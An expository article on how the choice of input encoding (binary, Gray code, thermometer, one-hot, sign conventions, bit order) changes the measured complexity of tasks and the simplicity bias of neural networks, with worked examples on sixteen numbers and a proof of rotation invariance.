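# How input encoding affects the measured complexity of functions learned by neural networks

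## Background: tasks, encodings and complexity measures

A function is a rule that assigns an answer to each input. A neural network learns one by adjusting many numbers, called weights, until its answers match a set of examples. Researchers often want to know how complex the learned function is, but the score they get depends on both the function and how they encode the inputs.

In base 10 or base 2, the last digit of a whole number is enough to tell whether the number is even. In base 3, it is not. Five is written as 12 and fourteen as 112, so both end in 2, but five is odd and fourteen is even. To tell whether a number in base 3 is even, a reader has to look at every digit.

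The reason is short. A number with digits d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on, counted from the right, in base b equals

n = d₀ + d₁b + d₂b² + …

If b is even, every term after the first is even, so n is even exactly when d₀ is. If b is odd, every power of b is odd, and multiplying a digit by an odd number doesn't change whether it is even, so n is even exactly when the sum of its digits is even. For example, fourteen is 112 in base 3, and its digits sum to 4. When b is odd, raising any digit by one changes whether the number is even.

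The choice of base also strongly affects trained networks. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained 56 small transformers to predict a distant term of the Collatz sequence, each using a different base. The networks for bases 24 and 32 got 99.7% of test cases right, while the network for base 3 got 25%. Charton and Narayanan attribute the faster learning in even bases to the fact that the last digit shows whether a number is even or odd. The networks also produced their answers in the chosen base, so the gap does not measure the effect of input encoding alone.

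### Tasks, encodings and encoded functions

Fourteen is even in every base. The *task* is this assignment of correct answers to objects, before anyone decides how to write the objects down. The objects may be numbers, words or images. The *encoding* is the rule that turns each object into the string or vector (a list of numbers) that a network or a complexity measure reads. The *encoded function* then goes from those strings or vectors to the answers. If t is the task, e the encoding and f the encoded function, then for every object x

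t(x) = f(e(x)).

The task t is the encoded function f applied after the encoding. If t is determining whether a number is even, f depends on the base in which the number is written. In base 2, fourteen is 1110, and f only has to check the last digit. In base 3, fourteen is 112, and f has to add up the digits and check whether the sum is even.

The formula also runs backwards. As long as the encoding gives different objects different codes, the task and the encoding together fix what f must do on every code. (If two objects with different correct answers share a code, no f can satisfy the formula at all.) A *re-encoding* is a one-to-one change from one encoding to another, such as the conversion from base 2 to base 3. It loses no information. If r is the re-encoding, the new encoded function is

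f′(z) = f(r⁻¹(z)),

which means: convert the new code z back to the old one, then apply the old function. The work of converting back may be trivial or it may be considerable, and f′ can inherit it.

A *complexity measure* assigns each encoded function a number intended to reflect how complex it is. Sensitivity, for example, counts the input bits that change the output when flipped individually. Lempel–Ziv complexity scores how many distinct patterns a string contains, and people use it as a computable proxy for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the string. Applying any of these measures to a task requires encoding its objects, or at least ordering them, so the statement "evenness is a simple function" is incomplete unless it specifies an encoding.

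### From weights to functions

The simplest common kind of network computes in layers. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, define it by a chain of equations, which in slightly different letters begins

h₁ = W₀x + c₀,  h₂ = W₁σ(h₁) + c₁,

and continues in the same way for as many layers as the network has. Here x is the encoded input, the W's are tables of weights, the c's are added constants, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. A popular choice for σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For a yes/no question the last layer produces a single number, and the network answers 1 if that number is above zero and 0 otherwise. The encoding comes in at the first equation. The network multiplies the encoded input by weights and has no other access to the object.

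Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same outputs, so it makes sense to identify a function by its outputs alone. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, do this by fixing a finite set of inputs and recording the network's output for each. When the inputs are strings of n bits, the set can include all 2ⁿ of them. The function's *truth table* is the list of its outputs on every possible input, in a fixed order. For example, if three bits represent the numbers 0 to 7 and an output of 1 means "even", the truth table of evenness is 10101010. With seven bits, a truth table has 128 entries, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible truth tables, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

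The fixed order is a convention. If we list the even numbers first and then the odd ones, the truth table of the same function becomes 11110000.

The *prior over functions*, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f before it has seen any data. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated P(f) by drawing weights at random up to ten billion times and counting how often each function came up.

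A network with one input and one weight is enough to show that the prior depends on the encoding. Suppose the network outputs 1 when w·x is above zero and 0 otherwise, and w is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the input bit is encoded as 0 or 1, a positive w copies the bit, while a negative w outputs 0 for both values because w·x is never above zero. If the bit is encoded as −1 or +1, a positive w still copies it, but a negative w reverses it. The constant function 0 therefore has probability one half under the first encoding and zero under the second.

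Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 that, when n bits are written as 0 and 1, a single-layer network without a bias term is equally likely to output 1 on any number of inputs from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. When the bits are written as −1 and +1, it always outputs 1 on exactly half the inputs, because each input that gets a 1 has an opposite that gets a 0. They reasonably treat this as a peculiarity of one very symmetrical network, since the two encodings soon gave similar results when they added layers. Even a mild re-encoding can therefore change the prior substantially, but the size of the change depends on the network.

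### Simplicity bias and why people care about it

*Simplicity bias* is a learner's tendency to produce functions that score low on some complexity measure. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) describes this tendency as well documented in deep networks. Much of the interest in it comes from trying to explain why large networks can generalize, meaning perform well on inputs that were not in the training data. These networks have more weights than training examples and can memorize even random labels, so classical theory would predict that they memorize the training data and do badly on everything else.

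In the seven-bit case, suppose a network has learned the correct labels for 64 of the 128 inputs. There are 2⁶⁴ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) ways to label the other 64, and all of them fit the training data perfectly. A learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on those inputs. Real networks often do far better, so they must be biased toward some labelings over others.

Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the prior does the steering. Their claim is that functions with short descriptions take up far more of the space of possible weights than functions with long ones, roughly according to the bound

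P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K is a computable approximation to Kolmogorov complexity and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. Each extra unit of complexity cuts the ceiling on a function's probability by a constant factor. If real-world tasks also tend to have short descriptions, and if training picks among the functions that fit the data roughly in proportion to the prior, then networks should generalize well on such tasks. The theory behind the bound does not prove that any bias exists. It says what form a bias will take if there is one, and the evidence that there is one comes from experiments.

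The bound applies to individual functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so a random network may well compute a complex function even though each particular complex function is very improbable. In one strongly biased network that Mingard and colleagues examined in 2025, these two effects nearly cancelled, and different levels of complexity came up about equally often. The same work provides better evidence that the bias matters. When they weakened the bias by widening the spread of the initial weights, the networks generalized worse on simple targets.

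*Neural Redshift* (2024), however, traces the simplicity bias of untrained networks to particular components, including ReLUs, and concludes that the bias is not inherent to neural networks. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found tasks, including some on tabular data, where this bias hurts performance, and improved performance on them with components that favor more complex functions.

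Shah, Tamuly and colleagues complained in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that the notion of simplicity "remains vague", but the problem today is more that it has too many precise definitions. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several that are not equivalent. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) compare two that concern the order in which a network learns. Spectral bias is the tendency to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Distributional simplicity bias is the tendency to learn averages in the data first, then how pairs of quantities vary together, and later more intricate statistics. Neither is a straightforward generalization of the other. Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that the real bias is towards whatever patterns are unusually frequent in the training data, and that patterns that look simple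 by both standards happen to be common, either in nature or because of how people collect data.

Both standards depend on the coordinates of the encoded input. How rapidly a function varies depends on which inputs count as close together, and an average is taken over the entries of the input vector. Changing the encoding can change which inputs are close or the value of the average.

### Where the encoding enters a measurement

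An encoding affects measured complexity through the network's input, the complexity measure's input, and the researcher's choice of which inputs to sample. The single-weight network showed the first effect, and the other two are harder to see.

In the seven-bit experiments of Valle Pérez and colleagues, the network takes seven bits at a time, but the Lempel–Ziv measure is applied to the whole truth table, written as a string of 128 characters. They note in an appendix that this string depends on the order of the inputs, "which is not a feature of the function itself". They used numerical order and judged the effect negligible for simple orderings. That is plausible for numerical order, but it doesn't extend to arbitrary orderings. A scrambled order can turn the regular string for evenness into one with no visible pattern, even though the network is unchanged.

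A researcher can therefore change the network's input without changing the measure's input, or the reverse, and not notice, because neither change produces an error message. The program that computes the score receives only a row of labels, not the vectors behind them. If the researcher rewrites the input bits as −1 and +1, the network's prior may change, but evenness keeps the same row of labels and the same score. Reordering the list may change the score but will not change the prior.

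The mismatch between a complexity measure and a network's input encoding can be large. Suppose a network reads the numbers 0 to 127 as one-hot vectors, which have one position per number and a single 1, and its random weights follow the same distribution at every position. These vectors don't encode that 6 is next to 7, or that 6 and 8 are both even. The untrained network is therefore exactly as likely to compute evenness as any other function that outputs 1 for 64 of the numbers, including functions with no pattern. Yet a Lempel–Ziv score on the truth table in numerical order is very low for evenness and high for most of the others. A researcher who compared these scores with the functions' probabilities would find no bias toward evenness over the patternless functions. That finding would be correct for one-hot inputs, but it wouldn't show whether the same architecture has such a bias when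 it reads the numbers as bits.

Researchers can test a network on every seven-bit input but not on every possible image, so for images they use a sample. Valle Pérez and colleagues used 1,000 random pictures from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, and Mingard and colleagues used 1,000 handwritten digits for their 2025 complexity scores on images. The function then amounts to a labeling of those 1,000 images. Other methods use inputs outside the dataset. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) mentions studies that analyze a network on evenly spaced inputs, or that follow its output along a path from one input to another. But whether inputs are evenly spaced depends on the encoding. Inputs separated by equal steps of pixel brightness are no longer evenly spaced when brightness is encoded on a logarithmic scale, and a straight path in one encoding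 can be a curve in the other.

Even a complete truth table involves a choice of sample, because the encoding determines which numbers it covers. The seven-bit strings represent the numbers 0 to 127. Writing these numbers in base 3 takes five digits, but there are 243 five-digit strings, so a test on all of them includes 115 numbers that the binary test left out. Charton and Narayanan avoided this problem by first choosing numbers at random from the odd numbers up to 10¹² and then writing them in a base.

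This leaves open how much the choice of encoding changes the measured complexity of a given task, and whether any notion of simplicity is independent of the encoding. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the second, more basic question with the invented color word "grue". It is hard to dismiss because a re-encoding can be arbitrarily contrived. For any yes/no task, one can add the correct answer to the front of every code in an existing encoding. The change is one-to-one, so it loses no information, and the task in the new encoding is just to read the first digit.

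## Calculating the complexity of one task under several encodings

An encoding that puts the correct answer at the front of every code has to be designed deliberately, but ordinary encodings can also change which of two tasks looks simpler. Sixteen numbers are enough to show this by hand.

The objects are the whole numbers 0 to 15, and the three tasks are "at least 8", "odd" and "odd number of ones". For the third task, the answer is yes when the number's binary form contains an odd number of ones. Thirteen is 1101, which has three ones, so its answer is yes in every encoding.

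Two of the encodings, standard binary and *Gray code*, use four bits. In Gray code, consecutive numbers differ in exactly one bit. The leftmost Gray bit is the same as the leftmost binary bit, and every other Gray bit is the XOR of the binary bit in the same position and the binary bit to its left.

| Number | Binary | Gray | At least 8 | Odd | Odd number of ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | 0000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
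| 1 | 0001 | 0001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0010 | 0011 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0011 | 0010 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0100 | 0110 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0101 | 0111 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0110 | 0101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0111 | 0100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1000 | 1100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1001 | 1101 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1010 | 1111 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1011 | 1110 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 1100 | 1010 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 1101 | 1011 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
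| 14 | 1110 | 1001 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 1111 | 1000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Of the other three encodings, one-hot uses 16 positions for these numbers. *Thermometer encoding* uses 15 bits, and bit k is 1 if the number is at least k, so five becomes five ones followed by ten zeros. The *scalar* encoding is the number itself, given as a single quantity.

These encodings differ in which numbers they place close together. In *Unary Coding for Neural Network Learning*, Kak (2010) compares several of them by Hamming distance, the number of places in which two codes differ. In binary, the distance between 3 and 4 is three, while the distance between 1 and 5 is only one. Gray code reduces the distance between 3 and 4 to one, but 1 and 6 are also at distance one. In thermometer code, the distance equals the difference between the two numbers. In one-hot encoding, the distance between any two different numbers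 is two.

### The measures

Most of the common measures apply to an encoded function f with n input bits. The majority function on three bits is convenient for checking the definitions. It outputs 1 when at least two of the bits are 1, so its truth table, with the inputs in numerical order, is 00010111.

An input is *relevant* if flipping it changes the output for at least one setting of the other inputs. Majority has three relevant inputs. A k-junta is a function with at most k relevant inputs (O'Donnell, 2021).

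*Average sensitivity* is the sensitivity averaged over all 2ⁿ input strings:

AS(f) = 2⁻ⁿ Σₓ (number of i for which f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)).

For majority, flipping one bit never changes the output at 000 or 111. At each of the other six strings, two of the three possible flips change it, so the average number of flips that change the output is 12/8 = 1.5 per string.

Two more measures come from rewriting f as a polynomial. Replace 0 by +1 and 1 by −1, in the output as well as the inputs. There is then exactly one way to write f as a weighted sum of products of different inputs:

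f(x) = Σ c(S)·x(S).

Here S runs over all sets of input positions, x(S) is the product of the inputs in S (or 1 if S is empty), and the coefficient c(S) is the average of f(x)·x(S) over all inputs. This is the *Fourier expansion*. Each product x(S) is the parity of the bits in S, because it equals −1 exactly when an odd number of them are −1. The *degree* of f is the size of the largest S with a nonzero coefficient, and the *number of terms* is the number of nonzero coefficients. Majority has the expansion

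½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃,

so it has degree 3 and four terms.

The expansion also gives the average sensitivity, as Filmus (2025), in *Introduction to Boolean Analysis*, derives:

AS(f) = Σ |S|·c(S)².

Flipping bit i reverses the sign of only the products that contain xᵢ, and the probability that the flip changes the output is the sum of c(S)² over the sets containing i. Adding these probabilities over all the bits counts each set |S| times, so the average sensitivity is the sum of |S|c(S)² over all sets. For majority, the three single-bit sets and the one three-bit set give 3 × ¼ + 3 × ¼ = 1.5, as before. A function with high degree can still have low average sensitivity. The AND of four bits has the maximum degree, 4, but its average sensitivity is only 0.5, because flipping a bit changes the output only when the other three bits are all 1.

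A function is *linearly separable* if there are weights w and a constant c such that f(x) = 1 exactly when w·x + c > 0. A network with no hidden layer can compute exactly these functions, which include majority.

If the inputs lie on a line, one can count the *label changes*, the places where neighboring inputs have different labels. The output of a network with one scalar input and a single hidden layer of m ReLUs consists of at most m + 1 straight pieces. Each piece crosses zero at most once, so the network can produce at most m + 1 label changes. A task with k label changes therefore needs at least k − 1 hidden units.

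An *ordered decision diagram* computes f by testing one bit at a time, always in the same order. Each test has one arrow for 0 and one for 1, leading to another test or to an answer. *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (Bryant, 1986) proposed deleting every test whose two arrows lead to the same place and merging all duplicate parts. Bryant proved that, for a given order, the resulting diagram is unique and has fewer vertices than any other diagram for the function. The size is the number of vertices, counting the two answers. Majority on three bits needs six vertices: one test of the first bit, two of the second, one of the third, and the two answers.

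The *Lempel–Ziv score* of a string, here the truth table in order of the codes, is the number of pieces it splits into. The pieces are cut from left to right, and each is the shortest that has no copy starting further left. Any leftover at the end also counts as a piece. Majority's table splits into 0, 001, 011 and 1, so its score is 4.

### Binary and Gray code swap the ranking

The binary bits, from left to right, are b₃, b₂, b₁ and b₀. "At least 8" is b₃, "odd" is b₀, and "odd number of ones" is b₃ ⊕ b₂ ⊕ b₁ ⊕ b₀, where ⊕ is XOR. Flipping any one of the four bits changes the value of "odd number of ones", so its sensitivity is 4, while the other two tasks have sensitivity 1.

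For Gray code we need to recover the binary bits from the Gray bits g₃g₂g₁g₀. Each binary bit is the XOR of all the Gray bits from the left end up to that place:

b₃ = g₃
b₂ = g₃ ⊕ g₂
b₁ = g₃ ⊕ g₂ ⊕ g₁
b₀ = g₃ ⊕ g₂ ⊕ g₁ ⊕ g₀

"At least 8" is still a single bit, g₃. "Odd" is now the XOR of all four Gray bits, so its sensitivity is 4. "Odd number of ones" is the XOR of the four lines, in which g₃ appears four times, g₂ three times, g₁ twice and g₀ once. Since the XOR of a bit with itself is 0, pairs cancel, leaving g₂ ⊕ g₀, which has sensitivity 2.

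| Encoding | Measure | At least 8 | Odd | Odd number of ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Relevant inputs | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Binary | Average sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Binary | Degree | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Binary | Terms, bits as +1/−1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Binary | Terms, bits as 0/1 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Binary | Linearly separable | yes | yes | no |
| Binary | Decision diagram size | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Binary | Lempel–Ziv pieces | 3 | 3 | 7 |
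| Gray | Relevant inputs | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Gray | Average sensitivity | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Gray | Degree | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Gray | Terms, bits as +1/−1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gray | Terms, bits as 0/1 | 1 | 15 | 3 |
| Gray | Linearly separable | yes | no | no |
| Gray | Decision diagram size | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Gray | Lempel–Ziv pieces | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Of the two parity-like tasks, "odd" is simpler in binary, but "odd number of ones" is simpler in Gray code. The same six measures agree on the ranking under each encoding, so agreement among measures doesn't show that a ranking is independent of the encoding. *Neural Redshift* found that scores from Fourier frequency, polynomial order and compressibility were closely correlated across random networks, but it computed all of them on the same regular grid of inputs. Its notation for the measures, C(X_grid, f), does make the grid an explicit argument.

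"Odd" in Gray code and "odd number of ones" in binary are the same encoded function, the XOR of four bits, so any measure that depends only on the encoded function gives them the same score. Such a measure can avoid the swap only if it rates the XOR of four bits as no more complex than a single bit, or no more complex than the XOR of two. The number of +1/−1 terms meets both conditions, but only because it gives every task in the table a score of 1, so it can't distinguish the tasks.

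The Lempel–Ziv rows need extra caution because several versions of the algorithm exist and sixteen characters is very short. A common later version repeatedly cuts off the shortest piece not yet in its dictionary. It produces seven dictionary entries for each of the three truth tables in binary order. Valle Pérez and colleagues scored 128-character strings, which leave more room for differences to show.

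### Codes that leave most strings unused

Binary and Gray code use all 16 four-bit strings, but thermometer encoding uses only 16 of the 32,768 fifteen-bit strings. Most single-bit flips of a thermometer code produce a string that represents no number, so average sensitivity is undefined until we choose how to treat those strings. The simplest choice is to count only flips that produce another valid code. In thermometer encoding, these flips change the number by one, so the average sensitivity is twice the number of label changes between consecutive numbers, divided by 16.

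On the number line, the label changes once for "at least 8" and 15 times for "odd". For "odd number of ones", adding 1 to a binary number flips its trailing ones and the zero to their left. The label changes when the number of flipped bits is odd, which happens in 10 of the 15 steps. The thermometer sensitivities are therefore 0.125, 1.875 and 1.25, respectively.

| Encoding | Measure | At least 8 | Odd | Odd number of ones |
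|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Label changes | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Scalar | Linearly separable | yes | no | no |
| Thermometer | Average sensitivity, valid codes only | 0.125 | 1.875 | 1.25 |
| Thermometer | Fewest bits that settle the answer | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Thermometer | Linearly separable | yes | yes | yes |
| One-hot | Fewest bits that settle the answer | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One-hot | Linearly separable | yes | yes | yes |

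"Odd number of ones" is simpler than "odd" under the scalar encoding, as it is under Gray code. By the ReLU bound, a network with one hidden layer needs at least 14 hidden units to compute "odd" from the scalar and at least 9 to compute "odd number of ones". A network can compute "odd" from binary digits with no hidden layer. Labeling the 16 numbers by coin flips gives 7.5 label changes on average, fewer than either task has under the scalar encoding, so by this measure both tasks are more complex than the average random labeling.

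Thermometer and one-hot encodings make every task linear. If hₖ is the one-hot bit for the number k, then any task t satisfies

t(n) = Σ t(k)·hₖ,

because the sum simply looks up the answer. With thermometer bits Tₖ the formula is

t(n) = t(0) + Σ [t(k) − t(k − 1)]·Tₖ,

where k runs from 1 to 15. Each label change contributes a +1 or a −1, and the other bits drop out. Linear separability therefore can't distinguish any task from any other under these two encodings, not even from a random labeling. "This task is linear" is informative about binary codes and empty about one-hot codes.

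Counting the bits each task needs still separates the tasks in thermometer code, but not in one-hot encoding. If we ignore some of the one-hot bits, the numbers they represent look identical, so those numbers must all have the same answer. Each of these tasks gives the same answer to at most eight numbers, so we can ignore at most eight bits and must keep at least eight. Sensitivity doesn't separate the tasks either, because flipping a single bit never turns one valid one-hot code into another.

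"At least 8" is the simplest task, or ties for simplest, in every row of both tables. This is partly a coincidence, because the threshold falls exactly where the leftmost binary bit changes. "At least 5" is b₃ or (b₂ and (b₁ or b₀)) in binary, which involves all four bits, while in thermometer code it is the single bit T₅. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) rely on this property of thermometer codes in *CRISP*, where they train rule-learning programs to reproduce the hidden units of image networks. The rules are ANDs of input bits and negated input bits, and a thermometer code lets a rule use a single bit to test whether a pixel's brightness exceeds a level. As Chan and colleagues point out, the choice of input bits determines which rules the programs can form.

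### Sorting the bits

Sorting can make some functions dramatically simpler. Take a string of n bits and move all the ones to the left, so that 0101 becomes 1100. If n is odd, the majority of the original bits is now just the middle bit of the sorted string. Parity becomes an alternating sum,

s₁ − s₂ + s₃ − s₄ + …,

where s₁ is the leftmost sorted bit. With three ones the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it is 0. A function that was as far from linear as possible is now linear. The reason is that a sorted string is the thermometer code of the number of ones.

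Sorting discards the positions of the ones. It maps the sixteen four-bit strings to only five, so it is not one-to-one and does not count as a re-encoding. For example, the binary codes of 1 and 8 both become 1000, so neither "odd" nor "at least 8" can be computed from the sorted string. The only functions that can still be computed are the *symmetric* ones, which depend only on the number of ones, such as "odd number of ones". Of the 65,536 functions of four bits, 32 are symmetric. Relying on a low complexity score after sorting therefore requires establishing separately that the order of the bits doesn't matter for the task.

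### 0/1 or +1/−1

Polynomials can also use bits written as 0 and 1. The formula b = (1 − x)/2 converts a +1/−1 value x to a 0/1 value b, so one polynomial turns into the other by substitution. XOR and AND of two bits show what happens:

XOR: x₁x₂ in +1/−1, and b₁ + b₂ − 2b₁b₂ in 0/1.

AND: ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂ in +1/−1, and b₁b₂ in 0/1.

For n bits, parity has one term in +1/−1 and 2ⁿ − 1 terms in 0/1. AND has one term in 0/1 and, for two or more bits, 2ⁿ terms in +1/−1. With twenty bits, each function has one term in one encoding and about a million in the other. *Exact versus Approximate Representations of Boolean Functions in the De Morgan Basis* (Chattopadhyay, Dahiya and Lovett, 2025) states the same contrast, but gives 2ⁿ terms for parity in 0/1, which is the count when the output stays in +1/−1 and there is therefore a constant term.

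The degree is n in all four cases. Neither substituting (1 − x)/2 for b nor reversing the substitution can raise the degree, so the two degrees must be equal. Average sensitivity doesn't change either, because it depends only on which flips change the output.

Swapping 0 and 1 in the inputs can change the number of terms just as drastically. The OR of n bits, written as a polynomial in 0/1 inputs, has 2ⁿ − 1 terms. If we negate every input bit, OR becomes 1 minus the product of the new bits, which has two terms.

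A network only has to approximate its target, so the counts for approximating polynomials matter too. Chattopadhyay and colleagues discuss polynomials that stay within ⅓ of the correct value on every input. In +1/−1, this tolerance reduces the count for AND from 2ⁿ to the order of n². For 0/1, they prove that the logarithm of the exact count is at most a constant times log n times the square of the logarithm of the approximate count. Large counts in 0/1 therefore mostly remain large, and the approximate count for parity still grows faster than any power of n.

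### The order of the inputs

None of the measures in the last few paragraphs changes if we merely list the same bits in a different order. The size of a decision diagram can change enormously. Bryant compared two functions of six bits:

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ and x₁x₄ + x₂x₅ + x₃x₆,

where multiplication means AND and addition means OR. Both check whether any of three pairs consists of two ones, and they differ only in where the partners stand. The first diagram has 8 vertices and the second has 16.

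This is because the order of the bits determines how much a reader must remember when reading them from left to right. If partners are adjacent, the reader only has to remember whether a complete pair has appeared and what the previous bit was. If all the first partners come before all the second partners, the reader has to remember every bit of the first half. A diagram's only memory is its current vertex, so it needs a separate vertex for each of the 2ⁿ possible first halves.

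With n pairs, the adjacent order needs 2n + 2 vertices, one test for each bit plus the two answers. In the separated order, the first half of the bits forms a complete tree of 2ⁿ − 1 tests. The second half needs another 2ⁿ − 1 tests, so the total with the two answers is 2ⁿ⁺¹ vertices. The adjacent and separated orders need 22 and 2,048 vertices for ten pairs, and 66 and about 8.6 billion for thirty-two pairs.

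Parity needs a diagram with 2n + 1 vertices in any input order, and Bryant showed that the diagram of a symmetric function never grows faster than the square of n. By contrast, when two n-bit numbers are multiplied, at least one bit of the product needs a diagram with at least 2^(n/8) vertices, whatever the order of the inputs. This is a stronger result than a single score because it covers a whole class of encodings. However, the class contains only reorderings of binary digits, and finding the best order for a given function is a very hard computational problem.

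### Reporting a score

A complexity score should come with its encoding and measure, as in "odd has average sensitivity 4 on four-bit Gray codes". The description must specify every choice that changed a score above: whether the bits are 0/1 or +1/−1, their order, which strings are valid inputs, and which version of Lempel–Ziv produced the score.

The next step is to score the task under at least two pairs of encoding and measure. The first pair should use the encoding the network receives. The second should keep the measure and change only the encoding, since changing both makes it impossible to tell which one changed the score. It also helps to score some random labelings under each pair, because raw scores from different encodings are not on the same scale. A random function of four bits has an average sensitivity of about 2, so "odd" scores well below random in binary and well above it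 in Gray code.

If changing the encoding reverses the complexity ranking of two tasks, as it does for "odd" and "odd number of ones", then the claim that one is simpler holds only for a named encoding. If the ranking stays the same, the claim holds for all the encodings tested. Whether the change would affect a particular network must be calculated separately, because some re-encodings change these complexity scores without affecting the network.

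## Working out which re-encodings a network cannot detect

Reordering the bits of every code can change the size of a decision diagram enormously. It makes no difference to a fully connected network, because every input feeds every unit of the first layer and the random starting weights follow the same distribution at every position. Rotations, a much larger class of re-encodings, also make no difference to such a network.

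In this literature, a *rotation* is any linear map that preserves the length of every vector and the angle between any two. This includes permutations of the input coordinates and reflections, such as reversing the sign of one coordinate. A rotation replaces each input x with Ux, where the matrix U satisfies UᵀU = I. (Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns exchanged, and I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged.) A learning algorithm is *rotation invariant* if applying the same rotation to all training and test inputs leaves its predictions unchanged.

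### Why the weights rotate with the inputs

Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020), in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network*, prove rotation invariance by comparing two training runs. Let W be the first-layer weight matrix and Z all the other weights and constants in the network. The first run uses inputs x and starts from W and Z. The second uses the rotated inputs Ux and starts from WUᵀ and the same Z.

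At the start, the first layer computes the same sums in both runs:

(WUᵀ)(Ux) = W(UᵀU)x = Wx.

The later layers receive only these sums, so both networks give the same output and make the same error.

Gradient descent then moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. For a single example, the gradient for W is δxᵀ, where δ lists how strongly the error responds to each first-layer sum. Since the sums are equal, δ is the same in both runs, and the gradient in the second run is δ(Ux)ᵀ = δxᵀUᵀ. After a step of size η, the weights of the second run are

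WUᵀ − ηδxᵀUᵀ = (W − ηδxᵀ)Uᵀ.

These are the first run's new weights, rotated. The updates to Z are identical in both runs because they depend on the input only through the first-layer sums. The same argument applies at every step, so after training, a rotated test input gets the same prediction as the original input does in the first run.

For example, suppose a hidden unit has weights (2, 3) and input (1, −1) in the first run, so it computes 2 − 3 = −1. If the rotation reverses the sign of the first input, the unit in the second run has weights (−2, 3) and input (−1, −1), and also computes 2 − 3 = −1. If ηδ is 0.5, the weights become (1.5, 3.5) in the first run and (−1.5, 3.5) in the second, so they still differ only in the sign of the first weight.

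The second run started from specially rotated weights. The rotation doesn't matter if the random draw is as likely to produce WUᵀ as W, which is true when the weights are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance. The predictions then have the same probability distribution under both encodings. They can still differ for a given seed, so a comparison with one seed per encoding will usually show a difference even though the distributions are identical.

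The argument also applies to the prior over functions, which is the case of zero training steps. An untrained network is exactly as likely to compute f as its rotated version f′.

### What the proof requires

Warmuth and colleagues list four conditions. The first layer must be fully connected. Its starting weights must be zero or come from a distribution that rotation leaves unchanged. Gradient descent must update them, and the updates to all other weights must depend on the inputs only through the first layer's output. The later layers can have any structure.

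Networks that fail some of these conditions may still be blind to a smaller class of re-encodings. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient Than Fully-Connected Nets?*, match classes of re-encodings with training methods for fully connected networks:

| Re-encoding | Optimizer | First-layer starting weights | Penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse signs of inputs | Adam, AdaGrad | Symmetric around zero | L1 or L2 |
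| Permute inputs | Adam, AdaGrad | Independent, same distribution | L1 or L2 |
| Rotate inputs | Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Independent normal, mean zero, same variance | L2 |
| Any invertible linear map | Newton's method | All zero | None |

Gradient descent also satisfies the first two rows, since sign reversals and permutations are rotations.

An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, and an L1 penalty adds up their absolute values. Rotating the weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). The sum of squares stays at 1, but the sum of absolute values rises to 1.41, so an L1 penalty favors weights that lie along the original axes.

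Adam, a common optimizer, fails for a similar reason. It divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. On the first step, this moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by the same amount. A gradient of (1, 0) produces a step proportional to (1, 0). After the 45-degree rotation, the gradient is (0.71, 0.71) and the step is proportional to (1, 1) with the same constant, so it is 1.41 times as long.

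Starting weights drawn independently from a uniform distribution also fail, because they fill a cube, and most rotations change the cube. Permutations and sign reversals leave it unchanged.

Convolution breaks more of the symmetry. A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights across an image, so its full table of weights is mostly zeros and repeated values. Rotating that table usually destroys the pattern, so the layer can't represent the result. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way can therefore ruin a convolutional network's performance, though it has no effect on a fully connected network.

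### Flipping bits and XORing them

In +1/−1 coding, flipping a bit reverses the sign of one input, which is a reflection. In 0/1 coding, it replaces b with 1 − b. Rotations preserve length, but flipping the first bit of 000 gives 100, which changes the vector's length from zero to one.

Even with a constant term, a network can detect when an input bit b is replaced by 1 − b. Since w(1 − b) = w − wb, the network can compensate for the flip by reversing the weight and adding w to the constant, so the two encodings allow the same functions. But for the flip to go undetected, the constant and the weight would have to start out correlated, and gradient descent would not preserve the relation between them. The flip doesn't change a function's average sensitivity in either coding, so the network can respond to a change that does not register in that measure.

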